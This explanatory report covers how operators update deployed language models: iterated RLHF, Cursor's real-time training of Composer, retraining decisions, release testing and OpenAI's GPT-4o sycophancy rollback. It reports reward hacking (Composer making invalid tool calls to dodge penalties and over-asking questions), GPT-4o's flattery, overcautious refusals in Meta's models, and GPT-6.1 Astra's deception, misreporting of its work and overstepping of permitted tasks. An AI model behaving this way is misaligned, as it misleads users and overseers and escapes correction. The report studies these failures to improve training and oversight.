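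Training in rounds raises further questions, such as what to do with the old labels and which model to start each round from. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the options over four rounds. Each round added labels on replies to 1,000 instructions, supplied by a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

| Choice in each round | Options tested | What worked best |
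|---|---|---|
| Labels | Newest only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling all rounds |
| Reward model | Newest only; several combined by averaging or by taking the lowest score | No clear winner among small models |
| Starting point | The original fine-tuned model; the previous round's model; a blend | The original model |

In the first round, the judge's score fell below zero when training moved the model too far from the original. By the fourth round, methods that restarted from the original model kept the score above zero at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method tried.

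The model each round started from mattered a great deal. When each round continued from the previous round's model, over-optimisation in the early rounds carried over, and the average score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of the previous model and its own starting point worked better but did not fix the worst runs. Even when new labels correct the reward model, they don't automatically undo what the language model learned from the reward model's earlier mistakes.

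Pooling means training on more data each round. If every round adds one batch of labels of the same size, the reward model trains on four batches in round four and ten across the first four rounds, compared with four in total without pooling. After a year of weekly rounds, the total would be 1,378 batches instead of 52. A fixed-size sample avoids this growth, but it did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone, which suggests that pooling helped mostly by supplying more data.

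The artificial judge used fixed preferences, so every old label remained correct. In practice, an operator whose content rules have changed can pool only the labels that are still valid. The language model had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, which is very small by current standards. Larger reward models narrowed the gap between pooling labels and combining reward models, so the ranking may not hold at full scale.

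Over-optimisation can spoil a single round even when a company has plenty of fresh data. Before Meta released version 12 of its character model, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic. Successful versions had usually reached between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. One failure is weak evidence for an exact limit, and another product would need a different one, but an unusually large predicted improvement is a good reason to check a candidate more carefully.

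### Updating after every 64 labels

"Online" training often means only that the model in training writes fresh replies for an existing reward model to score. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats this as a matter of degree, set by the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the replies. Refreshing the replies takes computing power but no people. "Online" can also mean continuous learning from human feedback, which needs new human labels throughout and is much harder to organise.

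*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules for this second kind of learning at Google DeepMind. Each method trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which wrote two replies to each of up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between the replies in place of human raters.

| Method | When the model changes |
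|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from the original model on all labels so far |
| Online | Slightly, after every 64 labels |
| Online with exploration | Slightly, after every 64 labels, with comparisons chosen to be informative |

All three alternatives learned more from the same number of labels than offline training did. The online method with exploration did best, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline training on 200,000. Shorter periods improve periodic training, but every period requires another full training run, so the amount of computation soon becomes excessive. The online methods avoid this by adjusting the existing models a little at a time.

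The performance of earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches. In these methods, each reply gets a push equal to the reward model's estimate of its chance of winning, minus one half. If one reply has a 70% chance, it gets a push of 0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to both pushes. Adding 0.05, for example, would change them to 0.25 and −0.15. In their runs, this change prevented the collapse without slowing learning, whereas reducing the learning rate or returning to an earlier saved version gave worse results.

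Exploration means choosing which replies to compare. The model writes 16 replies to each prompt, and 100 small additions to the reward model each estimate which reply in a pair would win. The system selects for labeling the pair on which these estimates disagree most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, it would select "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Both better comparisons and more frequent updates therefore reduce the number of labels needed, so an operator that only updated more often should expect smaller savings.

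Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would achieve as much as a billion collected offline. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the offline figure is 5,000 times beyond the data. The tenfold saving is better supported, though it comes from an artificial rater. That rater both supplied the training labels and judged the final models, so a model that learned to exploit the rater's peculiarities would have scored higher. Unlike this rater, people get tired, disagree with each other and change their expectations as the assistant changes.

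With real people, the pace would leave little time for checking. If 64 annotators worked at the same time and took two minutes per comparison, they would produce 20,000 labels in about ten hours, and the model would change more than 300 times in that period. The operator could still test the final model before releasing it. Continuous training is much riskier when the public is using the model as it changes.

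### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on real use in this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that a model developer can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately but not the programmer, so training in simulated projects leaves a gap that real use can fill.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version. Software in the editor records what users do next, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up, and Cursor converts these signals into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, runs tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

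The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that the signals are noisy and need large batches even then, and that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation. They report these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
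| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All of this comes from Cursor's account of its own product, which gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter wait could explain some of the drop in complaints, because a faster model might annoy people less even if its code were no better. The test also can't show that five-hour cycles work better than weekly ones, because Cursor did not compare the two.

Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, where releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). Most of the benefit came from showing users fewer unwanted suggestions.

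### How Composer escaped bad rewards

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a hard task. A real attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns nothing because the example never reaches training. Training therefore makes real attempts at such tasks less likely but doesn't discourage invalid calls, so the share of invalid calls grows. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as bad examples.

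In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edit to penalise. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward function never made asking too many questions a disadvantage, and without a correction the rate of edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

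Meta's thumbs-up data, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. Whether a model asks too many questions or too few can depend on how its developers score silence. An operator should work out what reward each possible action earns, including doing nothing, before automating the cycle.

### Whether live users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that hacks are also easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users object when their work isn't done, so each hack helps the company find a weakness in its training.

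Simulated training certainly has this problem. Cursor again found unexpected reward hacking when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. But the company's two examples from live training only partly support its argument, because in both cases people inside the company had to find and correct the fault. In the first, the reward based on users' reactions encouraged the model to ask too many clarifying questions, and staff discovered this by watching the rate of edits. In the second, users could presumably see the broken tool calls, but the company was throwing those examples away.

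Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking happens when that condition fails.

The argument is weakest for faults that users don't notice. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read the customer database. The programmer tests the page, keeps the edit and moves on, and the system records a success. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, whereas the attack may come a year later. If many users keep similar edits, training makes the flaw more common while the share of edits that users keep stays high. The simulated customers who thanked an assistant for a booking that didn't exist also approved work with a fault they hadn't noticed.

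Live users therefore help expose faults that quickly get in their way, and Cursor is right that a benchmark can miss these. To find hidden faults, the operator needs reviewers who look for them. For example, security specialists could check a random sample of the edits that users kept, and the operator could count any dangerous edit as bad, regardless of what the user did with it.

Cursor expects its feedback to become less frequent but clearer as coding agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of one edit. That should help with some faults that appear only after an edit, although users can still overlook a security flaw in a finished program. Longer tasks may also make a five-hour update cycle less useful, since users would not yet have judged many of them when the next version was ready.

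### Choosing a schedule

Few operators have enough traffic to copy Cursor's five-hour cycle. The invented assistant gets 950 ratings a week, or about 28 every five hours. Eight or nine of those would be thumbs-down, and one irritated user could supply most of them. The assistant also waits 30 days before training on labels, so it couldn't use newer ones. Its moderators review 1,000 drafts a week, or only about 30 per cycle.

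Updating a public model in rounds a few months apart works better than training it once or continuously. The operator can pool the labels that are still valid, restart each time from the same original model, and take training prompts from recent traffic. Between rounds, the operator can still change the system prompt or the filter within a day. Training once makes sense for a narrow tool whose users and rules rarely change. Continuous updating of a public model is hard to justify without very heavy traffic, quick and reliable evidence of whether each reply worked, and staff who watch for faults that the reward doesn't capture.

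| Schedule | Freshness of labels | Cost | Time for human review | Exposure to feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Labels describe the model from before training and grow less relevant as users and rules change | Lowest: one collection of labels and one training run | As long as the operator wants | Low: a filter's errors can enter the training data once but don't build up |
| In rounds, weeks or months apart | Newest labels describe the deployed model, while pooled ones are older | New labels and a full training run each time; pooled data keeps growing | Days or weeks before each update | Moderate: errors can pass from one round to the next, but people have time to find them |
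| Continuously, within hours | Labels describe the current version or one very close to it | Heavy traffic or constant labelling, plus automated training, testing and release | Hours at most, so automatic checks do most of the work | High: each version shapes the next one's data several times a day |

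## Deciding whether a batch of labels justifies an update

An operator that updates a model in rounds still has to decide whether the latest batch of labels justifies the next round, or whether a fault is bad enough to justify an extra update sooner. In most cases, the operator can decide by answering seven questions.

| Question | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fault lie in the weights? | Faulty replies, run again with one part of the set-up changed at a time | If not, fix the part that causes it |
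| May the operator train on the labels? | Permission and expiry date in each label's record | If not, use them only for permitted purposes |
| Do they describe the current model and content rules? | Versions stored with each label | If not, ask people to judge again |
| Do raters agree? | Independent judgements of the same replies | If not, rewrite the question or the rule |
| Does a reward model trained on earlier labels predict the newest ones? | Its accuracy on the new batch | If not, find out whether the batch contains something new or only noise |
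| Would a prompt, filter or rule change do? | A trial of that change on the same conversations | If so, make the change and keep the labels |
| Is there a test the labels did not shape? | Examples from other users, sources or dates | If not, build one before training |

### Where the fault lies

Lockhart and colleagues list several reasons why a deployed classifier starts to fail, including old or insufficient training data, new business requirements and a change in the format of incoming documents. New labels are a natural remedy for old training data, but if the format has changed, restoring the old format may be enough. An assistant can fail for similar reasons. Suppose users complain that it quotes last year's prices. If the prices come from a document that the software inserts into each prompt, retraining the model would not correct the document.

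The operator can check by rerunning the stored conversations, first unchanged and then with one part changed at a time, such as the system prompt or an inserted document. If the fault disappears, the changed part probably caused it. If the fault remains after every change, it is probably in the weights.

Each conversation needs several runs because the model draws its replies at random. A fault that affects a fifth of replies has an 80% chance of not appearing in one run, but only an 11% chance of not appearing in ten. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which describes how companies can check changes in the language models they depend on, also recommends repeating runs and storing the results with the prompt and model versions.

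### What the batch adds

Suppose the fault is in the weights and the operator has 2,000 new comparisons. The operator drops 150 that it has no permission to train on and 350 that concern an older model or a content rule that has since changed, leaving 1,500. Several raters judge a sample and mostly agree.

The operator can now set aside 400 of the comparisons and see how well the existing reward model predicts them. The operator then trains a new reward model on the other 1,100, together with the older labels that are still valid, and tests that model on the same 400. The accuracies below are invented.

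| Existing reward model | New reward model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 73% | The batch contains little that the reward model had not already learned |
| 57% | 72% | The batch contains something new that raters agree on |
| 57% | 58% | The labels conflict, or there are too few of them |

A rise in accuracy from 57% to 72% is a good reason to train on the batch, and it resembles what happened with Meta's successive batches. If accuracy stays near 57%, training a language model on these labels would mostly teach it noise.

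Reward model accuracy that was already 72% is harder to interpret. The reward model may score the faulty replies low while the deployed model still produces them, perhaps because training stopped early or included few prompts of that kind. An update could still help, but it would need more prompts, not more labels.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the existing reward model scores 62% on the 400 comparisons. The usual 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ comparisons is

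$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 5 points here. The accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 67%, and halving the margin would take four times as many comparisons.

Annotators' mistakes add to the uncertainty. If they pick the worse reply in a quarter of pairs, the margin around the reward model's true accuracy is nearly 10 points. The formula also assumes independent judgements. If 20 people made 20 judgements each, and each person's judgements correlate at 0.1 with one another, the 400 judgements give about as much information as 138 independent ones. The margin on the measured accuracy then grows from 5 points to 8.

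The batch can't show whether a candidate is better than the deployed model, because the candidate doesn't exist yet. That takes new comparisons between the two models' replies, and the operator should set aside money for them before it starts training. The number depends on how small an improvement the operator wants to detect. Let $d$ be the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Then the operator needs roughly

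$$n \approx \frac{(0.98+0.84\times 0.5)^2}{d^2} = \frac{1.96}{d^2}$$

comparisons. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% power), with a 5% risk of declaring a difference when the two models are equally good (5% significance). The last column assumes two minutes per comparison.

| True win rate of the candidate | Comparisons needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 | 7 |
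| 55% | about 780 | 26 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 163 |
| 51% | about 19,600 | 653 |

Small improvements are normal, since none of Meta's pre-launch character models won more than 52.5% of comparisons with its predecessor. An operator that collects only 780 comparisons would detect a true win rate of 52% about one time in five. If the operator finds no significant difference, the candidate could still be better or worse than the deployed model.

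The invented assistant's 950 weekly ratings aren't comparisons, because each user rated a reply without seeing an alternative. The operator could pair each of the 665 liked replies with each of the 285 disliked ones to get 189,525 pairs, but these would still contain only 950 judgements. Nearly all the pairs would also contain replies to different prompts from different people, so a reward model trained on them might learn only that people like holiday plans more than tax advice. The operator can use ratings to compare two versions of the assistant by assigning users to them at random, but this live test needs its own sample size.

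### Whether a cheaper change would do

A new prompt can sometimes suppress a fault that lies in the model's weights. *GEPA* (2025) describes an automatic way to find such prompts. A language model reads records of its own attempts at a task, describes what went wrong, then proposes and tests new prompts. This method learned faster and reached a higher score than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that made 24,000 attempts, which is a good reason to try changing the prompt before updating the weights. But *GEPA* used tasks with a definite score, such as competition mathematics, whereas the operator of a chat assistant may have to pay people to judge every trial prompt.

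A prompt change can also affect conversations it wasn't meant for. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring this by the share of test requests whose outcome differs between two versions of a system. The outcomes are broad types such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose a new line about medicines changes the outcome of 60 requests out of 1,000. Someone reads all 60 and finds that 45 concern medicines, while 15 are cooking questions that the assistant now declines. The operator can then reword the line. The measure misses changes within an answer, such as one wrong dose replacing another, so the answers also need checking.

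Long instructions become expensive when there is a lot to correct. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (Sharma, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to keep a language model up to date as a software project changed. The model had to name the files a developer should open to answer a question. Adding short English summaries of recent changes to the prompt was the quickest remedy when training wasn't feasible, but it made every prompt longer. Fine-tuning on the changes, mixed with older examples, gave the best balance of accuracy on new and old questions. Training a fresh model on the latest code gave the highest accuracy on new material but was the most expensive option.

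Without enough older examples, the model lost existing knowledge, but too many kept it from learning the changes. One mix that worked had two old examples for every new one. The questions had exact answers, so the same ratio may not suit a chat assistant, but an operator making a small update should still mix in older examples.

### A test the labels did not shape

Training labels can bias a test even if the operator never trains on the test examples. If the same 50 enthusiastic users supplied both the training and test sets, a candidate model that has learned their tastes will do well on the test but may disappoint everyone else. With Meta's failed version 12, the useful warning came from internal testers' conversations rather than user traffic.

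*RADE* recommends testing each update on two sets of requests. One set stays the same across updates, so the operator notices when an old ability gets worse. The other is new each time and reflects changes in what users ask. For the invented assistant, the fixed set could include the 300 acceptable questions about sexual health, and the new set could come from users whose labels never entered training.

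Before it sees the results, the operator should also decide what would count as failure. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends writing down which kinds of breakage are unacceptable for each use, then grouping the test cases by risk and setting a limit for each group. For example, the operator might reject any candidate that gives a wrong dose in even one of 200 test conversations or declines more than 3% of ordinary questions. The operator isn't ready to train until someone can name a result that would stop the release.

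### Research on when to retrain

Even a good batch of labels may not be worth an update yet, because updates cost money and can introduce new faults. Researchers have studied this trade-off mostly for classifiers, such as programs that predict whether a flight will be late.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a property firm whose model predicts house prices. If the prices of studio flats change but its customers ask only about mansions, retraining would hardly help them. The paper's method therefore counts the old model's errors on recent data, giving more weight to errors on cases like those customers ask about. It compares this weighted count with the model's errors on its training data, because a new model can't fix errors on questions that were always hard. The system retrains when the increase passes a threshold,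 chosen because it would have given the lowest total cost on past data.

They also tuned a fixed schedule on past data and compared both methods with the best possible schedule, which they could calculate only afterwards.

| Extra cost compared with the best possible schedule | Threshold | Fixed schedule | Never retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 17% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 141% |
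| Forest types | 26% | 38% | 189% |

The fixed schedule was slightly better for flight delays but much worse for electricity prices, where it cost more than never retraining at all.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast future costs instead of measuring only the present loss. The total cost of a plan over $T$ periods is

$$C = \alpha R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{error}_t$$

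Here $R$ is the number of times the operator retrains, and $\text{error}_t$ is the error rate of the model in use in period $t$. The number $\alpha$ is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

In each period, the method uses a simple regression on the records of earlier models to forecast how the current model and a newly trained one would perform. It then estimates the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including any later retraining in each case. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it retrains only if the 95th percentile of the total cost, which is close to the worst case, is lower with retraining than without.

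Regol and colleagues tested this rule on five real datasets, including flight delays, online reviews and wildlife photographs, and two artificial ones. Averaged over a range of retraining costs, the rule's total cost was 2% to 19% lower than that of a fixed schedule tuned on past data. The saving was only about 2% on the two review datasets. It was largest on the wildlife photographs, but they ran only three trials there.

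A rule that reacts to events can also do worse than a schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated models that could retrain between 5 and 20 times. One rule retrained the model when its error rate passed a threshold, and another when a statistical test detected a change. After sudden or gradual changes in artificial data, a fixed schedule was 8.6 to 16 percentage points more accurate than either rule. The threshold rule used about two-thirds or more of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change arrived, while the statistical test often missed gradual changes. When conditions alternated, both rules did slightly better than the schedule, but the difference could have been due to chance.

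This doesn't contradict Regol and colleagues, since Dasari's rules trigger retraining after an alarm without comparing its cost with its benefit. The simulations also favored scheduled retraining, because the change always came halfway through, when about half of the scheduled retraining remained. In practice, a bad week of ratings shouldn't automatically trigger an update.

Another recent result in favour of flexible timing is weak because the model being updated was so poor. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a program to decide when to update a classifier of late flights. Updates took 88% less time than on a fixed schedule, and the F1 score rose from 0.17 to 0.21. But both scores are below the roughly 0.30 that a classifier would get by calling every flight late, given that about 17.5% of the flights were late.

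Classifiers are simpler to manage than assistants because their predictions are either right or wrong, and the studies assume that the correct answers eventually arrive. A letter to a landlord has no single correct version, and an update that improves an assistant's letters may make its arithmetic worse. The exact gains therefore don't carry over to assistants, but the comparison of costs still applies and should include cheaper remedies. For example, *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lets the operator do nothing, adjust a model's probability estimates, retrain it, or do both, and sets the cost of retraining at five times that of adjustment. That ratio is an assumption, and for an assistant the difference in cost between editing a prompt and running an update is probably much larger.

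### Two faults in the invented assistant

Suppose an update of the invented assistant costs 20,000 dollars for training, labels and tests, and has a 10% risk of making something else worse, which would cost 15,000 dollars to fix. The expected cost is 20,000 + 0.1 × 15,000 = 21,500 dollars. The operator values each repaired reply at 2 dollars, based on the support calls it avoids. The next scheduled update is eight weeks away and would repair the fault at no extra cost.

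| | Fault in 1% of shown replies | Fault in 3% of shown replies |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies per week | 950 | 2,850 |
| Value of repairing them, in dollars per week | 1,900 | 5,700 |
| Weeks needed to recover 21,500 dollars | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| Value gained in eight weeks, in dollars | 15,200 | 45,600 |
| Result of updating now, in dollars | −6,300 | +24,100 |

An extra update would eventually recover its cost for either fault, but only the 3% fault justifies one now. For the 1% fault, the scheduled update will arrive before the extra one has recovered its cost, so the operator should wait. Updating now and waiting break even at a fault rate of about 1.4%.

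In the terms used by Regol and colleagues, a week in which every reply was faulty would cost 190,000 dollars, so $\alpha$ is 21,500 / 190,000, or about 0.11. An extra update therefore has to prevent faults equal to 11% of one week's replies. They also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile:

$$R \le T - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}$$

where $L$ is the most that one more period of newer training data can change the error rate. If the result is below one, the operator shouldn't retrain at all. With $T = 8$ weeks, that happens when $L$ is below about 0.2 percentage points, so very slow decline can always wait for the schedule.

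The case for repairing the 3% fault now is weaker than it looks in the table. If training and testing take two weeks, the repair has only six weeks to earn back its cost, and its value falls to 34,200 dollars. If the update also removes only 60% of the faulty replies, that value drops to 20,520 dollars and the operator loses money. Adding a line to the prompt would also change the decision if it prevented 80% of the faulty replies, because the update could then repair only the remaining 0.6%, which is worth 9,120 dollars over eight weeks.

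The fault rate is also an estimate. If moderators find 15 faulty replies in a random sample of 500, the true rate is probably between 1.8% and 4.9%, and that whole range is above the break-even rate. If they find 5, the range is 0.4% to 2.3%, so an update might still be worthwhile. The next step is to read more randomly chosen replies, which costs far less than an unnecessary update.

### Safety faults that cannot wait

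The calculation gives absurd answers for rare but dangerous faults if it values each repaired reply at 2 dollars. Suppose one in 10,000 shown replies, or about 9.5 a week, recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Repairing them would be worth 19 dollars a week, and the update would take nearly 22 years to pay for itself. The update breaks even over eight weeks if preventing one such reply is worth about 280 dollars, and few people would value avoiding a possible overdose at less than that.

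For a fault like this, the operator should first contain the harm, for example by having the filter withhold all replies that state a dose for the drugs involved. The operator can then prepare a small patch using pairs of wrong and corrected replies that a pharmacist has checked. It doesn't need to show that the patch saves money, but it still needs an independent test and permission to use the conversations.

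Nie and colleagues describe a narrow repair to Meta's AI characters, which often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected failures from live traffic for fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. They also found that the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, and collected extra preference pairs to correct it. On a set of difficult test cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. If the team had corrected only the language model, later training against the same reward model would probably have brought the fault back.

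A large effect takes little data to confirm. If the deployed model fails in 60 of 100 test conversations and the patched model fails in 5, those conversations are enough to show that the patch works. Side effects are harder to detect, because it takes about 4,900 ordinary comparisons to show that a candidate is worse when it loses 52% of them.

Safety patches need particular care because they can make a model refuse too much. In two of Meta's versions before the public launch, needless refusals rose above 30% on internal test conversations, which Nie and colleagues attribute to overcautious safety tuning. Later versions brought the rate down. The operator should therefore test the drug-dose patch on questions the assistant ought to answer, such as how far apart to take two ordinary tablets, as well as on the questions that exposed the fault. If the patch fails these tests, the operator can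 leave the filter in place while preparing a better patch.

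## Testing, releasing and reversing an update

A candidate can fix one fault and still make the assistant worse in other ways, so operators test each one in several steps, starting with those that don't expose users to it.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out labels | Lower quality on kinds of reply that people have already judged | New habits that no labeller has seen |
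| Behaviour tests | A known fault, such as flattery, even when users enjoy it | Any fault for which nobody wrote a test |
| Expert trial use | An odd tone or habit that no test covers | Rare faults, and effects that take weeks to appear |
| Small A/B test | Changes in how users rate and use the assistant | Small changes, and harm that users like or don't notice |
| Staged release | Faults too rare to appear in a small test | Harm that develops after the last stage |
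| Monitoring | Sudden changes in complaints, refusals or ratings | Slow changes, and users who leave without complaining |
| Rollback | Nothing by itself, but it ends a fault that another step found | Harm that has already happened |

A testing step protects users only if a bad result can block the release. OpenAI already had most of these steps for ChatGPT in spring 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists tests on fixed datasets, trial use by in-house experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. But the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to block a release, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

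### Why the training reward can't be the only judge

A candidate model can over-optimise against the reward model used to train it, scoring well without writing better replies. The operator therefore needs a second judge that was not used in training.

Meta's failed version 12 won 70.7% of reward-model comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which shows how much a second judge can change the result. A team can measure both win rates without live users, so it can notice a disagreement like this before release.

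The 65% limit that Meta then adopted is one team's rule of thumb, and Nie and colleagues give it as 70% elsewhere in their paper. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement rose again. However, the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emoji use, which had increased in versions 11 and 12, so the recovery doesn't show how much the limit helped.

Live measures can mislead too. Meta measures engagement depth only among people who used the product during the test. Suppose 500 light users send 2 messages each and 500 heavy users send 20, for an average of 11. If a bad update drives away half the light users, the average among the remaining users rises to 14, even though nobody is sending more messages. Meta also reports engagement breadth, which would fall in this case.

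### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI prepared an update to the model with several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing training signals.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of an update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the replies from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees.

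The offline tests also looked good, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If so, people inside the company had identified the fault before release and lacked only a formal measurement of it.

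OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot said it had potential. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

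Meta's live test exposed the problem with version 12 because people used it less, but OpenAI's live test favoured HH because users liked it, at least during the test. Thumbs ratings had helped to train HH and were also among the A/B test's measures, so the test partly repeated the mistake made in training. Testing HH on more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong result.

### What is known about the cause

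OpenAI is a first-hand source for the contents of the update, its test results, the missing sycophancy test and the dates. Its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is less certain, and the company calls it an "early assessment". OpenAI thinks that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs ratings probably made the shift worse. Memory increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

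Changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main reward puts an honest reply 0.4 ahead of a flattering one, while each of three new rewards puts the flattering reply 0.5 ahead. Each new reward gets 15% of the total weight, and the main reward keeps the rest. Adding one new reward leaves the honest reply 0.265 ahead, but adding all three puts the flattering reply 0.005 ahead.

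| New rewards added | Honest reply's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.400 |
| One | 0.265 |
| Two | 0.130 |
| Three | −0.005 |

A team that tested each new reward separately would find that the honest reply scored well ahead in every test. Only a test of all the changes together would show it falling behind. To find the cause afterwards, the team could train versions that each leave out one change. OpenAI's account describes no such experiment for GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how much of the fault came from the thumbs ratings.

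Other accounts give the ratings a larger role. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal review found OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the ratings seemed to be newly used, since OpenAI had collected them for years. But the first statement describes learning from such ratings as part of OpenAI's usual method, so it isn't clear from outside how much the update changed.

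### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to experts' trial use of models, improve its offline and live tests, add an opt-in trial phase for some releases, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

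OpenAI did add the sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This check fills a gap in April's live test, which had measured only whether people liked the replies.

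However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same kind of scoring produced the test results, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to satisfy the scorer. Outside research makes a real improvement more likely. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a study involving City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also describes work by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, that found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

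The record on announcing updates is harder to judge. OpenAI published an addendum with safety evaluations for the update to ChatGPT's default model that it launched on 3 October 2025, comparing the new version with the one from 15 August. That is far more than it offered for the April update. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* is a dated public list of changes, but readers can't tell from it whether the company left out a change it considered minor.

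The promise to block launches over behaviour faced a public test on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, so OpenAI gave up these gains by holding it back.

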